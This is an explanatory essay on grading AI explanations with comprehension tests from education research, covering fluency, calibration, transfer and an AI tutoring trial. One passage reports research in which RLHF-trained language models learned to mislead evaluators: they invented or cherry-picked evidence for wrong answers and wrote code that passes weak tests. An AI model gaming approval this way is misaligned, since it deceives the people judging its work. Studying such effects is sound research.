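# Using comprehension tests from education research to grade AI explanations

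## What understanding is and how it can be tested

A comprehension test is a set of questions or tasks for finding out what a person has taken from a lesson, text or video. Education researchers have built and argued about such tests for decades. Researchers can use the same tests to grade explanations written by AI systems, which people now read often. Contractor and Reyes (2026) note in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* that college-age users send nearly half of all ChatGPT messages, and that more than a quarter of those messages concern learning.

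The explainer is whoever or whatever gives an explanation, such as a teacher, textbook, video or chatbot. The learner is the person who receives it. Understanding means what the learner can afterwards answer, predict, do or explain without the explainer's help, and confidence means how well the learner believes they understand. This definition of understanding is narrow because it includes only what an outsider can check, not the inner experience of grasping an idea.

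### Four things an evaluation may record

Suppose a chatbot has explained something to a hundred people, and an evaluator wants to know how well it did. The evaluator can ask people whether they liked the explanation or feel they understand it, or watch them solve problems, either with the chatbot open or on their own. Only the unaided work is direct evidence of understanding. The other three measures are usually easier to collect, and they would be good substitutes if they rose and fell with unaided performance.

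People's ratings of an explanation often do not match how much it helps them on a test. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) taught 400 adults to write equations for problems about fencing, some of which involved gates or dividers. Everyone tried three practice problems. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation. A second group also read a general explanation, and a third read that plus an AI model's account of any mistake they had made. A fourth group worked towards the answer with an AI tutor that asked leading questions. Compared with the first group, the other three rated the feedback as more helpful by 0.45 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average) and thought the session had prepared them better by 0.33. They had no reliable advantage on the test that followed. Their estimated performance was better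 on problems close to the practice ones and slightly worse on the other two types, but these differences could all be due to chance.

On the problems closest to practice, the tutored group scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the two groups that only read explanations, and its members also rated their own learning higher. Ratings therefore rose both where learning improved and where it did not, and an evaluator who had only the ratings could not have told the two cases apart.

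People can also understand more without feeling that they do. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Only some were allowed to use AI. Those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on an unaided test right afterwards, but the two groups rated their own knowledge almost the same on a scale from 0 to 10.

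Good performance with help can also be mistaken for understanding. Soderstrom and Bjork's *Learning Versus Performance* (2015) reviews the evidence for separating performance, which an observer can see during practice, from learning, which shows only in what people later retain or transfer. AI can widen the gap between the two because it can do the whole task. Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly 1,000 high school mathematics students in Turkey. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group practised with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, another with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and a control group with traditional resources such as the textbook. The plain chatbot raised performance during practice by 48%. Those students then scored 17% below the control group on an exam taken without the chatbot, according to the summary in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026).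 The version with hints removed this harm, but Asher and colleagues point out that students who used it learned no more than the control group.

People who use AI help do not always do worse without it. In the mathematical proof course described in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students with earlier access to AI support earned higher homework scores and then did about as well as everyone else on an exam without it. Much may depend on how people use the help. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), adults solved a board-game puzzle with an AI assistant and then related puzzles alone. Those who put their own reasoning into words tended to do better alone, and those who asked for the solution tended to do worse. But the players chose how to use the assistant, so the better players may simply have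 talked to it differently.

### Explaining a subject and explaining the AI

An AI system can explain a subject, or it can explain its own answer or behaviour. A chatbot that tells a pupil why a thrown ball slows is explaining a subject. The explanation can be checked against physics, and the pupil can take the same test as a pupil who heard it from a teacher. A bank's AI model that turns down a loan and lists its reasons is explaining its own decision. A customer or bank clerk who understands that explanation should be able to predict what the model will do with a different application, or spot a case it is likely to get wrong.

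A single reply can succeed as one kind of explanation and fail as the other. If a learner asks a chatbot why it gave a certain answer about the ball, the chatbot might explain gravity correctly when it had actually reproduced the answer from its training data. The learner would know more physics but have a false idea of how the chatbot produced its answer.

Sneirson, Chai and Howley, in *A Learning Approach for Increasing AI Literacy Via XAI in Informal Settings*, name several measures used in research on explaining AI systems to their users: satisfaction, the user's mental model (their picture of how the system works), task performance and trust. Satisfaction is a form of liking, and trust is closer to confidence than to knowledge. Task performance is evidence of understanding only if the person works without the help. The measures designers use in practice can be even looser. Sneirson and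 colleagues interviewed nine designers of interactive web pages that explain how AI techniques work, and six mentioned praise and public response as a measure of success. One did not know how to measure success, "but people like them on Twitter and that seems good".

### A ball thrown straight up

One small piece of physics is enough to show how the four main tests of understanding work: the transfer test, teach-back, the concept inventory and the misconception probe. Suppose a learner has just read this:

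> If we ignore the air, gravity is the only force on a ball thrown straight up once it has left the hand. Gravity pulls the ball down with the same strength for the whole flight. The ball slows on the way up because this pull acts against its motion.

The passage is correct, and it conflicts with what most beginners believe. The education researcher John Clement asked first-year college students to draw the forces on a coin just after someone has tossed it, and many drew an upward force from the hand (recounted in Singh and Schunn, 2016, *Connecting Three Pivotal Concepts in K-12 Science State Standards*). They thought this force is stronger than gravity while the coin rises, gradually fades, and equals gravity at the top. Clement found that about 90% of students believed that motion requires a force in the same direction before taking an introductory physics course, and over 70% believed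 it afterward.

The simplest thing to try is a retention question, whose answer the explanation stated: "What forces act on the ball after it leaves the hand?" A learner who replies "only gravity" has kept the sentence, perhaps without being able to do anything with it. "Gravity and the throw" means that the sentence did not stick or that the older belief won. (Psychologists also use the word for durability: Pan and Bjork (2020) define retention as keeping knowledge over weeks, months or years. A delayed test measures that.)

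A transfer question makes the learner use the idea on a problem that the explanation did not contain. A learner might be asked, "A window cleaner stands on a platform that is rising steadily at two metres per second. A metal scraper slips out of her hand. Seen from the street, which way is the scraper moving just after it slips, and which way does the force on it point?" The scraper is still moving up, and keeps rising for about a fifth of a second, while the force on it points down. A learner who answers that it drops at once because nobody threw it still thinks upward motion needs an upward push, even if they got the retention question right. This is fairly near transfer, because only the scene has changed and the physics is the same; far transfer would change much more. The question tests transfer only if the explanation did not already cover the scraper, since otherwise the learner could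 answer from memory.

Teach-back asks the student to act as the teacher: "A friend missed the lesson. Tell her in your own words why the ball slows down, stops and comes back." A good answer attributes all three to one steady pull. "The throw wears off and then gravity takes over" reveals the belief in a fading force that Clement recorded, while a near copy of the passage reveals very little. These answers are hard to grade. Robertson, Goodhew and colleagues (2021), in *Impetus-Like Reasoning as Continuous with Newtonian Physics*, collected answers from 577 physics students about a swinging pendulum ball. One student wrote of a "force of movement" that keeps the ball going. Another wrote that an earlier force had started the motion but "is not affecting the ball anymore". A hurried grader might mark both wrong for bringing in an extra force, yet the second student lists the right forces for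 the moment in question. Robertson and colleagues object to treating even the first answer as a mere misconception, since a teacher can build on it. A marking scheme for teach-back has to set how much credit such half-right answers earn.

A concept inventory is a standard multiple-choice test of a field's core concepts. An item in that style might read:

> A tennis ball, thrown straight up, is halfway to its highest point and still rising. Ignoring the air, the total force on it
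>
> (a) points up and is getting weaker.
> (b) points up and stays the same until the ball turns.
> (c) is zero, because the throw and gravity cancel out.
> (d) points down.

The right answer is (d). The wrong options, or distractors, are meant to attract learners who hold particular wrong ideas. Option (a), for example, is the dying force again. In a real inventory, the distractors come from research on learners' errors. A learner who guesses blindly has a one in four chance of getting this item right. Singh and Schunn describe a subtler problem, that after instruction many students reason correctly in one setting but fall back on the old idea in another. An inventory therefore needs several items on the same concept. The best-known inventory, the Force Concept Inventory, has five items on the link between force and motion, according to *Model Analysis*.

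A misconception probe reveals which wrong idea a learner holds. For example, a probe about a ball thrown into the air might ask, "Is the total force on the ball up, down or zero (i) while it rises, (ii) at the very top, (iii) while it falls?" The correct answer is "down" all three times. "Up, zero, down" comes from a learner who thinks force always points in the direction of motion. "Down, zero, down" suggests someone who accepts gravity but thinks that nothing can be pulling on a ball that has stopped. The pattern of answers matters more than the number of right ones. *Applying a resources framework to analysis* (2007) makes this point about an older test with similar three-part questions. The learner who answered "up, zero, down" got the last part right for the wrong reason, so a score of one out of three would credit them with partial understanding they do not have.

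### From answers to evidence

A learner who gets the scraper question right may have already known the answer, so a researcher needs a comparison to tell whether the explanation helped. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, students were randomly assigned to labs, and the lab that could use AI was also chosen at random. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in talents and interests that nobody measured, so a later difference between them comes from the treatment or from chance. The control group had no AI but still had web search and an online library, so the result measures what AI adds to those tools. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), the control group worked through 15 fraction problems with no assistance, so the study compares AI use with unaided work. The other group lost its AI assistant without warning before the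 last three problems, which were the same for everyone, and did worse on them than the control group.

A pre-test measures what learners know before an explanation, and a post-test measures what they know after it. Physics educators often report the normalized gain, which is the rise in score divided by the largest possible rise. A rise alone proves little about the explanation. Asher and colleagues found that scores on one type of fencing problem rose from 15% to 64%, although the session had not taught that type. The rise was similar in all four groups, so it can't be attributed to any one style of feedback. The researchers had also admitted only people who got the opening question wrong, and some of them would probably have done better on a second attempt regardless of what happened in between.

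The timing of a test also matters. When Contractor and Reyes tested their students again a week later, without notice, the AI group's lead had shrunk from 7.2 points to 3.9. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 7 percent of the time, so some of the gain probably lasted, but this is not certain. In the first test, students in the AI group also broke the rules against outside help more often, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains 17 to 22 percent of the immediate gain. Nobody broke the rules in the second test.

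Raw points are hard to compare between tests, so researchers convert them to an effect size:

d = (mean of the treated group − mean of the control group) / standard deviation

The 7.2-point difference equals an effect size of d = 0.28, which implies a standard deviation of about 26 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with AI would score at about the 61st percentile of the control group. Scores on the longer second test were less spread out, so its 3.9-point difference equals d = 0.21. For comparison, Contractor and Reyes cite a median effect of 0.10 across 747 randomised trials in education. This somewhat favours their result, because those trials used standardised tests, while the 0.28 comes from five questions on a topic that students had studied minutes before.

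A measure is reliable if its results are consistent. Two members of Asher's team scored every answer separately, without knowing which group it came from, and agreed 98% of the time. For questionnaires, researchers often report Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people answer related items similarly. It was 0.94 for the five items on how interesting the session was. Reliability is necessary, but it doesn't show what a score measures, so a confidence scale could be almost perfectly reliable and still be a poor guide to understanding.

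A test of understanding is valid if there is a sound argument for reading its scores as understanding. That argument has to rule out other ways of getting the same score, such as guessing, a memorised phrase, hidden help, or a right answer for a wrong reason. For the tennis-ball item, a researcher might interview learners who chose (d) to check that they can say why. Validity also depends on how people use the test. If the explainer has seen the scraper question in advance and rehearsed it with the class, the score can no longer be read as understanding, even though the question's wording hasn't changed.

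### Measuring confidence against knowledge

To compare confidence with understanding, a researcher has to record both in the same units. A common method, which *Does increasing social presence enhance the effectiveness of writing explanations?* follows, is to have learners state from 0 to 100% how sure they are of answering correctly, and then to subtract what they actually achieve:

calibration bias = mean confidence − proportion correct

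A learner who answers 20 questions about forces with an average confidence of 80% and gets 11 right has a proportion correct of 55% and a bias of 0.80 − 0.55 = +0.25. A positive bias means overconfidence, and zero means that confidence matches knowledge on average. If a smoother explanation raises the learner's confidence to 95% without changing the number of right answers, the bias grows to +0.40, and the learner is less able to judge when to ask for help. A low bias doesn't prove that an explanation is good, because telling the learner that the topic is easy to get wrong might cut confidence to 55% and the bias to zero without teaching any physics. Bias should therefore be reported together with the proportion correct.

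A bias of zero also doesn't mean that learners know which of their answers are wrong. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* treats that as a separate ability. Someone who is 55% sure of every answer and gets 55% right is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

AI help can raise people's scores and still leave them overconfident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments in which Fernandes and colleagues gave people logic problems like those in law school admission tests. In the first study, participants who had a language model to help them scored about 3 points above the baseline but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. Both figures come from work done with the AI available, so they don't measure how much participants understood on their own.

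Confidence is easy to raise, and a score on a badly chosen test may be nearly as easy to raise. A teacher whose pay depends on learners' answers to the scraper question, or an AI tutor whose training rewards learners' right answers to it, can raise the score by explaining forces better or by drilling learners on that question. Researchers call it score inflation when scores rise more than knowledge does. These tests therefore need to be compared on whether they distinguish learners who understand from those who are merely confident, and whether they still do so when the explainer is rewarded for the score.

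## The Harvard lecture experiment and the feeling of learning

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) describes a physics experiment at Harvard that compared a polished lecture with an active class, in which students try to solve each problem before anyone shows them how. Students learned less from the lecture but felt that they had learned more. Like the lecture, a chatbot's explanation is smooth and complete, and the reader can follow it without doing any of the work.

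### Same handouts, two kinds of class

The researchers ran the experiment twice, in the autumn and spring introductory mechanics courses, with a total of 149 students. In the twelfth week of each course, they randomly assigned students to two rooms, with instructors the students had not met before. Room A had the active class and room B the lecture for static equilibrium (how forces balance on an object at rest), and the rooms swapped for fluids. In this crossover design, every student and both instructors took part in both kinds of class, so a difference in results can't simply come from one room having keener students or a better teacher.

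Students in both classes received the same handout of key concepts, equations and practice problems with blank space for the answers. In the lecture, the instructor gave explanations and demonstrations and solved the problems while students filled in the blanks. In the active class, students first tried each problem in small groups while the instructor walked around asking questions and offering help. The instructor then gave the same full solution as in the lecture. Short explanations from the instructor still took up about half of the active class. The two classes contained the same information and differed in whether students struggled with a problem before they saw the solution.

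At the end of each class, students rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class". They then took a 12-question multiple-choice test that didn't count towards their grades.

An instructor who believed in active classes and knew the test questions could have steered the groups towards them. To prevent this, the researchers did not show the tests to either instructor. The colleague who wrote the tests did not see the slides or handouts and worked only from a list of learning objectives, so he or she could not borrow wording or examples from the class. Both instructors had the same training in active teaching and similar experience of lecturing, and neither tried to persuade the students that one method was better.

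Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after the active class than after the lecture, but rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average student from the active class did better on the test than about 68% of the lecture students, but felt they had learned less than about 71% of them. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. The pattern was similar for both topics and varied little between instructors. Students were also more likely to want all their physics classes taught like the lecture than like the active class.

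This finding compares two ways of teaching, so it doesn't imply that the most confident students within a single class had learned the least. It also doesn't measure overconfidence, because a test score can't be subtracted from a rating on a five-point scale.

### Fluency

Deslauriers and colleagues think that much of the mismatch between felt and actual learning comes from fluency, the sense that something is easy to take in. Students feel they are learning when they can follow an explanation easily and feel they are failing to learn when they are stuck on a problem, even if the effort of getting unstuck is what teaches them. Beginners are also poor judges of their own learning, so they rely on cues like fluency. The researchers add that students who are new to active learning may not recognise the struggle as useful.

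Of the 17 students interviewed, 15 described the active class as disjointed compared with the lecture, and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion. All but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. None complained about working in groups, which one might have expected to be the main reason for disliking the class.

The survey results also fit the fluency account. Students who agreed that "the instructor was effective at teaching" rated their own learning 0.51 standard deviations higher than those who didn't. Further interviews showed that students took "effective" to mean clear, organised and smooth. Once the researchers accounted for this rating, the type of class no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned. This evidence is weakened by the fact that each student gave both ratings on the same survey, so a general liking for the instructor could have raised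 both.

An experiment that changes only the delivery is more convincing. Deslauriers and colleagues recount one by Carpenter and others, who showed people a five-minute video of a lecturer. In one version the lecturer spoke fluently, and in the other the lecturer avoided eye contact and spoke haltingly and unclearly. Viewers of the halting version thought that they would remember less, but they remembered just as much. Fluency changed people's confidence and had no effect on their learning. This suggests that the smoothness of the Harvard lecture explains why students felt good about it, while their lower scores came from the lack of practice. An explanation could then be both fluent and effective, provided that it also gives the learner something to do. (Physics videos have produced a similar split between clarity and learning, as a later section describes.)

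The Harvard students were tested straight after each class, so the results can't show whether those from the active class would still have been ahead a month later. Each student also had only one class of each kind, so we don't know whether they would have judged their learning more accurately once they were used to active teaching. There is some evidence that students' feelings can change. In another course that used active teaching throughout, the instructor began with a 20-minute talk on how fluency misleads people. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students reported that they thought better of active learning, but a semester of practice might have changed their minds even without the talk.

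The students were also unusually well prepared. Those who already knew more physics judged their learning somewhat more accurately, so Deslauriers and colleagues expect a larger mismatch between perceived and actual learning among weaker students, though they did not test this.

### Whether AI explanations have the same effect

Fluency is a poor guide to whether an AI model's answer is correct, since a model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read AI models' explanations of their answers to exam and trivia questions and estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. Most participants did not know enough to check the exam answers themselves. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50 to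 63% of them right. When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers also matched the wording to the probability that the model assigned to its answer, so that an explanation opened with an expression of doubt when that probability was low. This narrowed the gap "between what LLMs know and what people think they know", as Steyvers described it to UC Irvine (2025), and helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

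These participants rated an AI model's answers, whereas the Harvard students rated their own learning, but the two kinds of confidence may be connected. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* suggests that readers may find it hard to tell an explanation they understood from one that was merely fluent. It also describes an experiment, *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), in which people became more or less sure of their own judgments depending on how sure an AI system sounded, and the effect persisted after the AI was gone.

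In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied whether explanations help people notice that an AI model is wrong. They gave high school graduates eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, together with an AI model's answers. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong. The participants were in five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the model's raw reasoning trace, the working text it produces before it answers, and a third saw a summary of that trace. The last two groups read explanations that a different AI model had written afterwards. One group's explanations were one-sided, arguing that the answer was right, and the other's were two-sided, with arguments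 for and against it.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall | Found the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | (none given) |
| Raw reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

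Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations make people accept answers regardless of whether they are right. People who read one-sided explanations accepted more of both right and wrong answers, but people who read a raw trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest (47.3%) among people who saw no explanation and lowest (40.9%) among those who read both sides.

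The experiment was also small. Each figure for accepting wrong answers comes from about 100 judgments. Two groups of that size have to differ by roughly 14 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and none of these figures differ by that much.

Palod and colleagues asked people whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People rated one-sided explanations the most helpful, although the model that wrote them had played no part in solving the problem. The raw traces, which were the only texts the answering model had produced on its way to the answer, got the lowest ratings. Even a trace can be an unreliable record of what happened inside the model. People can therefore feel that they have seen how an AI model works after reading a text that contains no record of it.

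Palod and colleagues separated the judgments by these ratings and found that people were worse at detecting errors when they found a trace convincing. People who found a trace helpful accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they did not find it helpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct. This pattern was much weaker for summaries and reversed for one-sided and two-sided explanations, where people judged answers better when they found the text helpful.

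The comparison also can't show that being convinced caused the errors, because people weren't randomly assigned to find a trace helpful. Most of the unhelpful traces accompanied wrong answers, so people who rejected an answer because they disliked its trace were usually right.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied how persuasive explanations were in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw an AI model's prediction, and some also read an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow the AI more often, judge less accurately and become worse at knowing when they were right.

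Accuracy did not change significantly, and Marusich and colleagues found no good evidence that the explanations affected how well confidence matched accuracy. People followed the AI more often when they had an explanation, but persuasive language was not the reason. The increase was clearest for neutral explanations and smaller for extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because people found them overdone.

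A further, unplanned analysis suggests why following the AI more often did not make people more accurate. Much of the increase in following came from cases where the AI was wrong, and these errors offset the gains on other cases. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, which may have limited the harm. Someone who asks a chatbot for an explanation usually gets no such feedback.

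### Where explanations and study guides helped

Explanations did help people who had no idea of the answer. Before each problem in the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants said whether they could solve it. When they said they could not and saw only the AI's answer, 46.7% of their judgments were correct, no better than chance. The figure was 51.2% with a one-sided explanation, 56.7% with a two-sided one, 57.0% with a summary and 58.9% with a raw trace. Except with summaries, the gains were larger among people who thought they might solve the problem given more time. Their accuracy was 47.4% with the answer alone and 64.0% with a two-sided explanation. People who said they already knew the answer did best without any explanation, but there were probably few such cases because the problems were so hard.

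All these gains were in judging an answer while the explanation was still visible. The participants may not have become better at solving such problems themselves.

In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension*, Klopukh (2026) tested people after taking the AI's text away. 273 students at the University of Maryland read six passages about natural and social science, then studied each one for another five minutes. One group only reread the passages. A second also had a study guide written by ChatGPT. A third had an interactive version of the guide with 20 blanks to fill in, each with four options to choose from. Students predicted their test scores after the first reading and again after studying, then answered 13 questions on each passage.

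The three groups did about equally well on the test, both on questions about stated details and on questions that required them to connect ideas. Their overconfidence (predicted minus actual proportion correct) differed:

| Study method | Overconfidence after first reading | Overconfidence after studying |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary ChatGPT guide | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Interactive ChatGPT guide | 0.06 | 0.06 |

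After the first reading, overconfidence rose in the other two groups. The interactive guide prevented this rise but did not lower students' overconfidence. A plausible reason for the difference is that choosing words for the blanks showed students what they had failed to take in. Students who used the interactive guide also did better on the few questions whose answers had appeared in the blanks, although the evidence that they beat the rereading group on these was weak.

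Students enjoyed both guides more than rereading, and they enjoyed the ordinary guide most. An evaluator who went by enjoyment would therefore have picked the ordinary guide, whose users ended up most overconfident, though not reliably more overconfident than the students who reread.

At Harvard, effort lowered the feeling of learning and raised test scores, but in Klopukh's experiment it limited confidence without improving scores overall. So an evaluator can't just reverse the ratings and assume that people learned more from explanations that left them less confident.

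### What happens when ratings become the goal

Researchers still sometimes evaluate explanations by ratings alone. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people the kind of charts specialists use to see which inputs influenced an AI model's predictions. The charts covered seven tasks, such as assessing credit risk or looking for defects in circuit boards. Participants saw every chart both with and without an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent AI model. With the explanation, their agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and their trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

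Truss and colleagues didn't test whether participants could read the charts any better. They acknowledge that the explanations may have improved understanding or may have created an illusion of it. They found that the rise in trust was closely tied to the rise in perceived understanding, but this doesn't show which happened, because an illusion of understanding could increase trust too.

One of the explanations shows how ratings could rise for other reasons. It described a picture that highlighted a suspicious area on a circuit board, and ended by reporting that such pictures had raised inspectors' rate of detecting defects from 82% to 93% in an earlier study. That result is a good reason to trust the system, but it doesn't help anyone read the picture. Perceived understanding also rose more for this example than for the other six. A comprehension test could have shown whether people had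 learned to interpret the picture or were just impressed.

This uncertainty matters more if developers train an AI model to earn high ratings. Suppose an AI tutor can either explain a solution straight away or ask the learner to try the problem first, and its training rewards it when learners say they have learned a lot. If those learners react like the Harvard students, the ones who get immediate explanations will rate their learning 0.56 standard deviations higher, but score 0.46 standard deviations lower, than the ones who try the problem first. Training will then push the tutor towards immediate explanations, even if nobody intends it to.

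Deslauriers and colleagues warn of the same problem with human teachers: a brilliant lecturer could win better student evaluations than a colleague whose students learn more. But high ratings and better learning can occur together. In the fencing experiment by Asher and colleagues, the students with an AI tutor gave high ratings and also did better on the problems closest to practice.

In an early experiment on how training on approval affects AI models, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training chatbots. In the usual form of RLHF, people rate a language model's outputs, and developers train a separate "reward model" to predict those ratings. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* describes applying this method to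 language models that were small even for 2024. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Human evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and earned more money if they got it right.

Training raised evaluators' approval rate by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on the reward model, but barely changed how many answers were correct. To see whether the model had become more misleading, Wen and colleagues looked at questions that it got wrong both before and after training. With a reward model designed for this task, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. With one based on chatbot users' preferences, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained models had learned to defend wrong answers by cherry-picking or inventing evidence and by making arguments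 that were consistent but false.

In a second task, the model wrote programs. Wen and colleagues had noticed that people usually checked a program with only two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Evaluators' approval rose by 14.3 points, again with little improvement in correctness. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and some that were partly wrong passed every test the evaluators wrote. A teacher who drills a class on the scraper question does something similar, because the reward depends on a small sample of what the learner is supposed to know.

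Evaluators with more than three minutes would probably have caught more of the wrong answers about the passages. Later experiments with newer AI models have found smaller effects on people's judgment. Palod and colleagues suspect that RLHF is one reason one-sided explanations are so persuasive, but their participants accepted 58.0% of wrong answers with such an explanation and 54.2% without one. Marusich and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. But neither experiment compared the same model before and after training on approval, so they don't show whether this training still makes newer models more misleading.

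## Transfer tests and the Eedi trial of an AI mathematics tutor

Ratings can rise without any learning, so an evaluator needs a test. A transfer test is harder to pass from memory than a retention test. It is also hard because people often don't realise that something they know applies to the problem.

### The general and the tumour

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, asked university students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The doctor can aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Of 50 students given the problem with no preparation, 8% thought of this solution.

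Another group first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force would set off mines on the roads, but a small one would not, so he splits his army into small groups that take different roads and arrive together. The researchers told these students that the story might help, and 76% of them found at least part of the ray solution. A third group read about a general who sends troops down the same roads in the same way, but to impress a dictator with a parade. Only 49% of this group found the solution. Students carried the solution over more easily when the problem in the story also resembled the ray problem.

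These students could reread the story and knew that it might be relevant. In a later experiment, 27 students memorised three stories, including the fortress story, for what they thought was a memory test. After a short break, they tried the tumour problem. When the researchers mentioned that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 students (92%) solved it. Without this hint, only 3 of 15 (20%) did, and two of those three gave partial solutions and said they hadn't thought of using the stories.

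On average, the two groups recalled about 32 and 34 of the fortress story's 43 statements, so a retention test would have given them practically the same score. The groups were small, but chance is very unlikely to produce a difference as large as 92% against 20%.

To transfer an idea, a person has to notice that it applies and then adapt it to the new problem. People who understood an explanation can therefore score low on a transfer test because they didn't think of using it. An evaluator can check for this by giving everyone who fails a hint that the explanation applies. When Gick and Holyoak did this with 17 students who had memorised only the fortress story, 41% solved the problem unprompted and another 35% solved it after the hint.

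Reading the fortress story also led students to suggest fewer other solutions, an average of 1.17 against 2.12 for those who read nothing. A test that gives marks only for the expected solution would not show this difference.

### Near and far transfer

The students met the fortress and the tumour minutes apart in the same experiment, although the two subjects seem far apart. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) argue that psychologists had been comparing different things, which is why they had disagreed for a century about whether far transfer happens. They describe nine dimensions along which a test can differ from the original lesson.

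Three of these concern what the learner carries over:

- the skill itself, which may be a fixed routine or a general principle
- the change in performance that the tester looks for, such as greater speed or accuracy
- the demand on memory, which is low if someone tells the learner which idea to use and high if the learner has to think of it.

The other six concern the setting: the subject, the place, the time that has passed, the purpose (such as schoolwork or daily life), whether the learner works alone or with others, and the format of the task.

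The tumour problem is far from the fortress story in subject but near in place, time and format. Removing the hint changed only the demand on memory, and the success rate fell from 92% to 20%. The question about the window cleaner's scraper would be further from the thrown ball if someone asked the learner at work, a month later, why a dropped tool had kept rising. Barnett and Ceci conclude that researchers shouldn't try to estimate a single effect size for far transfer, because the result depends so much on which dimensions a study changes.

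Even near transfer is harder to fake than retention, as long as the learner works alone. The learner can't answer the new question by recalling a sentence or copying the solution to the old one, and has to choose an idea and adapt it. But if the chatbot is still open, the learner can have it solve the new problem too. Learners can also still guess the right answer if the question is multiple choice.

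### Three ways to measure the same tutoring

The LearnLM team at Google and the education company Eedi used both repeated and new questions in a trial they describe in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). LearnLM was a version of Google's Gemini model with extra training for teaching. The trial ran for seven weeks at five British secondary schools, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 who were already using Eedi's website in mathematics lessons.

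Eedi divides mathematics into short units of multiple-choice questions with four options each, and every wrong option corresponds to a common misconception. When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, the website offered help and then showed the same question again. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive a static hint, a short text written in advance for the wrong option they had chosen. The other 74 pupils chatted with a tutor. The website randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or LearnLM, so the same pupil could have both. The chat window looked the same for both.

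Every message LearnLM drafted went first to one of 17 experienced teachers, who could edit or replace it before it was sent. The teachers sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged, and a later check found five factual errors in the drafts and nothing harmful. When they changed or replaced a draft, the most common reason was pacing, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had the right answer. The trial therefore tested an AI model supervised by a teacher, and the results may not hold for the model by itself.

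The researchers measured whether pupils answered the same question correctly on the second attempt, whether they "resolved" the misconception by getting any later question in the unit right, and, as the transfer test, whether they got the first question of the next unit right. The table shows the researchers' estimates, adjusted for pupils' performance before the trial, and the score expected from guessing.

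| Outcome | Guessing | Static hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question again | 33.3% | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Misconception resolved | 66.7% | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 25.0% | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

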